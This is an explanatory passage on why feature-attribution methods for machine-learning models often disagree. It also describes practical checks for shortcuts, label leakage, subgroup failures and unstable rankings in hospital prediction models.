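In the example, the rank agreement between any two methods is 0, although all three lists contain the same features. The researchers compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the top 11 words in news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, or about one word in the same position. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which had 20 features, than on the defendant data, which had seven. Hospital models often have more features than either of these datasets, but none of the data was medical.

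The methods sometimes agreed. LIME and SHAP had a rank agreement of 0.85 when they ranked whole regions of photographs instead of single pixels. On the same photographs, the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers also asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of the responses, people chose a method because of its theory or how recent it was, and in another third because the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when looking for faults. If one ranking puts a patient's identification number first and another puts lactate first, a reader who follows intuition will discard the one that exposes the problem.

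*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the displays less confusing, but two methods can agree on a misleading answer, when a disagreement might have prompted someone to investigate. People can also manipulate rankings to hide a feature that a model uses.

### Checks for a suspicious entry

An odd entry in a ranking is a reason to test the model, and the right test depends on the suspected fault.

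Developers can test a suspected shortcut by removing the feature and retraining the model. A drop in accuracy confirms that the model had relied on the feature, but not that the feature was a shortcut, because removing a useful measurement or a suppressor variable also lowers accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, a correlated feature may have taken its place, as wheezing might for asthma, so developers should also try removing related features together. Retraining requires access to the model and its data, which a hospital that buys commercial software may not have. For images, the hospital can add the suspected tag and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

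Testing at another site can reveal shortcuts that depend on one hospital's scanners, staff or record-keeping, provided the other site differs in the suspected respect. A lower score there may have another cause, such as a different mix of patients, so it helps to compare the original model with one retrained without the suspect feature. If the feature was a shortcut, the retrained model should lose less accuracy than the original at the new site.

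To check for label leakage, developers need to audit the time stamps that show when each value became available to the software. A blood sample drawn at 14:00 may not have a result until 15:10, so a prediction at 14:30 must not use that result. Developers should also measure accuracy using only predictions made before the first order that suggests clinicians suspect the disease, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model. Deleting antibiotics from the features would not be enough if orders for fluids or blood cultures reveal the same suspicion.

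Comparing subgroups can expose a model that predicts the wrong target or fails for some patients. Developers can check whether one group is sicker than another at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare the share of cases the model detects in each group. These comparisons are imprecise when groups are small. If a model detects 10 of 20 sepsis cases in one group, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so hospitals may have to pool their records.

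To check whether a ranking is stable, the developer can draw many random samples of patients, retrain the model on each and compare the rankings. If lactate comes first in 55 of 100 repetitions and vasopressor dose in the other 45, a clinician should not give much weight to which one ranks first. But this check does not detect shortcuts, because an antibiotic order that leaks the diagnosis could come first all 100 times.
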